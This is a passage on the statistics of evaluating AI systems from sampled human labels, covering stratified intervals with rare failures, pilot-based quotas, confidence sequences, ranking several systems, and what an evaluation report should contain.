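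Spertus and colleagues demonstrate the problem with two equal strata. In each, 1% of the values are 0 and the rest are 0.5050505, so the average is 0.5. They use the standard test, a stratified version of Student's t-test, to test the hypothesis that the average is no more than 0.5. The hypothesis is true, so a test at the 5% level should reject it at most 5% of the time.

If the sample contains no zeros, every value is 0.5050505. The estimated standard error is then zero, and the test rejects the hypothesis with apparent certainty. With n draws per stratum, the chance of this is 0.99²ⁿ. In larger samples the test can also reject when the sample contains a few zeros but fewer than expected. The table gives the total chance of a false rejection, calculated from this set-up.

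| Draws per stratum | Zeros expected in the sample | Chance of a false rejection |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.5 | 61% |
| 50 | 1 | 37% |
| 100 | 2 | 13% |
| 150 | 3 | 20% |
| 300 | 6 | 15% |

The error rate is still three times its stated level with 600 draws in total. It rises between 100 and 150 draws because the sample becomes large enough for the test to reject even when it contains a single zero.

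This population resembles a stratum tagged safe, and also the cards in a comparison audit, where nearly every card matches its record and a few have serious errors. In the earlier example, some samples contained no harmful responses among the 293 from the safe stratum. The estimated variance of that stratum is then zero, so it adds nothing to the interval's width. The usual formula gives an interval of 1.3% to 1.7%, when the true rate is 2.45%.

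A simple remedy is to calculate an exact binomial interval for each stratum and add the intervals up, weighted by stratum size. For both intervals to hold 95% of the time, each needs a confidence level of 97.5%. After 293 clean labels, the rate in the safe stratum could still be as high as 1.5%, so the overall interval becomes 1.3% to 3.1%, which includes the true rate. This interval is wider than necessary, since the rates are unlikely to be at their limits in both strata at once. The stratified audit tests described earlier avoid some of the excess width by testing combinations of stratum rates.

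Having very few labels in a stratum can make intervals too narrow even when failures are not rare. If 20% of the items in a stratum are failures and the team labels only two, both get the same label 68% of the time, and the stratum's estimated variance is then zero. With 100 labels and judge-based quotas fixed in advance, Liu and colleagues found that the nominal 95% intervals for the system Post + reranking contained the true rate only 85.5% of the time.

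### Coverage after a pilot

Quotas learned from a pilot make the intervals even less reliable. Liu and colleagues repeated the sampling many times for each of the 19 AttributedQA systems and counted how often the usual 95% interval contained the true rate. Every design in the table uses 250 labels, starts with a proportional pilot and gives all labels in a stratum equal weight.

| How the remaining quotas were set | Coverage of 95% intervals, lowest to highest system |
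|---|---|
| Judge-based, ignoring the pilot's outcomes | 93.75% to 95.08% |
| Learned from the pilot | 75.24% to 91.22% |
| Average of learned and proportional | 92.17% to 94.02% |
| Average of learned and judge-based | 88.09% to 93.54% |

The last rule usually gave more accurate estimates than the first, but its intervals were much worse. A team that has to show that a failure rate is below some limit may therefore prefer the first rule.

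Bias accounts for part of the shortfall. When Liu and colleagues switched the fully learned quotas to an unbiased way of combining the labels, coverage was still only 85% to 93%. Their variance estimates were also right on average, but most were too low and a few were very high. The median estimate was 55% to 75% of the true variance, depending on the system. When they used the true variance instead, coverage rose to between 94% and 95.2%.

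Real teams do not know the true variance. They can fix their quotas in advance, merge the smallest strata, or test the whole procedure on an earlier pool in which people labelled every item.

### Checking the results as labels arrive

The usual interval is also designed for a single look at the data. If a team checks five times, each after the same amount of new data, the chance that at least one of its 95% intervals misses the truth is about 14%. Stopping as soon as the result looks clear makes it more likely that the reported interval is one of those misses.

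A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each label, with a 95% probability that all of them contain the true value. The team can therefore check the results whenever it likes, stop early or collect more labels than planned. Some versions use the betting stakes described for election audits. These versions stay valid for small samples and rare failures because they rely on the known limits of each outcome, here 0 and 1, instead of assuming that the estimate follows a bell curve.

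However, these intervals are wider than ordinary ones. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) uses one simple formula that, with 1,000 labels, gives a margin of about 4.8 points either way at any failure rate. An ordinary interval from the same number of labels has a margin of 3.1 points at a failure rate of 50% and 0.6 points at 1%. Versions that adapt to the observed variance are narrower than the simple formula's intervals.

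Requiring a valid interval for every stratum takes many more questions than requiring only an overall one. Hait simulated a comparison of two systems on questions from four strata, with a true difference of 7.3 points, and stopped when the interval for the difference excluded zero. With one interval for the overall difference, the median run used 965 questions. With separate intervals for the four strata, combined into an overall one, the median run used 4,520, even with the best of the allocations tested. An ordinary interval, computed only once, would have an even chance of excluding zero after about 290 questions, but a team would have to choose that number beforehand without knowing the difference.

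Separate intervals let the team report a result for each stratum and change the weights later. If the team needs only the overall result, it should not use them. If it knows how many labels it will collect and will analyze them only once, it does not need a confidence sequence.

### Choosing the best system

A design that improves most of the estimates can still make a ranking worse. Liu and colleagues ranked the 19 AttributedQA systems, which all answered the same 1,000 questions, using 250 labels for each system. Judge-based quotas lowered the error for most systems but identified the best system less often than proportional quotas did.

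| Design | Best system found | Pairs in the wrong order | Share of true top three found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional quotas | 99.07% | 6.68% | 96.16% |
| Judge-based quotas | 97.21% | 6.85% | 94.49% |
| Proportional pilot, then judge-based | 98.67% | 6.41% | 96.08% |
| Pilot, then average of learned and judge-based | 99.40% | 5.99% | 95.86% |

Judge-based quotas therefore picked the wrong winner in 2.8% of runs instead of 0.9%. With 100 labels per system, the figures were 14.2% and 10.1%. With 350 labels, both were below 1%.

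A ranking depends on the errors in the differences between systems. For systems A and B,

Var(Â − B̂) = Var(Â) + Var(B̂) − 2 × Cov(Â, B̂)

If people label the same questions for both systems, an unusually hard set lowers both estimates, and much of that error cancels in the difference between them. If each estimate has a standard error of 2.5 points and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference is also 2.5 points. If new quotas cut each estimate's standard error to 2.3 points but leave fewer questions in common, so that the correlation drops to 0.2, the standard error of the difference rises to 2.9 points.

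Liu and colleagues worked through one random list of questions for all systems, so that the systems shared as many questions as the quotas allowed. Judge-based quotas still reduced the overlap in errors. This loss of overlap accounted for about 80% of the increase in the average variance of the differences between systems, but it was not the main reason for picking the wrong winner. For the differences between the best system and its two closest rivals, most of the increase in variance came from less precise estimates of the individual systems, and gains for mid-ranked systems do not help identify the winner.

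The third design in the table ranks fewer pairs of systems in the wrong order than proportional quotas do, but it finds the best system less often. A team should therefore decide whether it needs a single winner, a shortlist or a full ranking, and test its design on that task.

### What to report

Readers need to know how the team formed the strata and how many labels each one received to judge a stratified estimate. The table is an example of a sufficient report, with invented results for the coding tasks used earlier.

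| Part of the report | Example |
|---|---|
| Target | Failure rate of one model on a fixed pool of 10,000 coding tasks, with one saved response per task |
| Tags | A named model version tagged each task easy, medium or hard from the task text alone. The team saved one set of tags before sampling. On 200 random tasks, a programmer agreed with 82% of the tags. |
| Weights | 5,000 easy, 3,000 medium and 2,000 hard tasks, counted by tag |
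| Quotas | Proportional and fixed before labelling: 512, 307 and 205, with no missing labels |
| Outcomes | Programmers judged every sampled response without seeing its tag: 26, 92 and 164 failures |
| Estimate | 27.5%, the stratum failure rates weighted by the counts above |
| Interval | 25.5% to 29.5%, from the ordinary stratified formula with the finite-population factor, calculated once. It covers the choice of tasks from this pool, but not new tasks or new runs of the model. |

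The agreement figure matters mainly if the team also reports failure rates by difficulty. They should then state whether each rate uses the model's difficulty tags or the programmers' own judgement, and whether the team kept the original sampling weights.

Reports on other designs need extra details. If the team ran a pilot, the report should give the number of pilot labels, the rule for setting quotas from them and how they entered the estimate. If the team stopped early, the report should state the stopping rule and use an interval that accounts for it. A comparison of systems should include an interval for the difference between them and the number of questions they shared.

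Under Fiedler's checklist, evaluators who used a judge to decide any outcomes should report the correction method, the number of human labels used for it, and the judge's error rates with intervals. If they compare models, they should also report whether the models shared one correction and how much J differed between them. When those figures look bad, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of choosing the method with the most favourable result.
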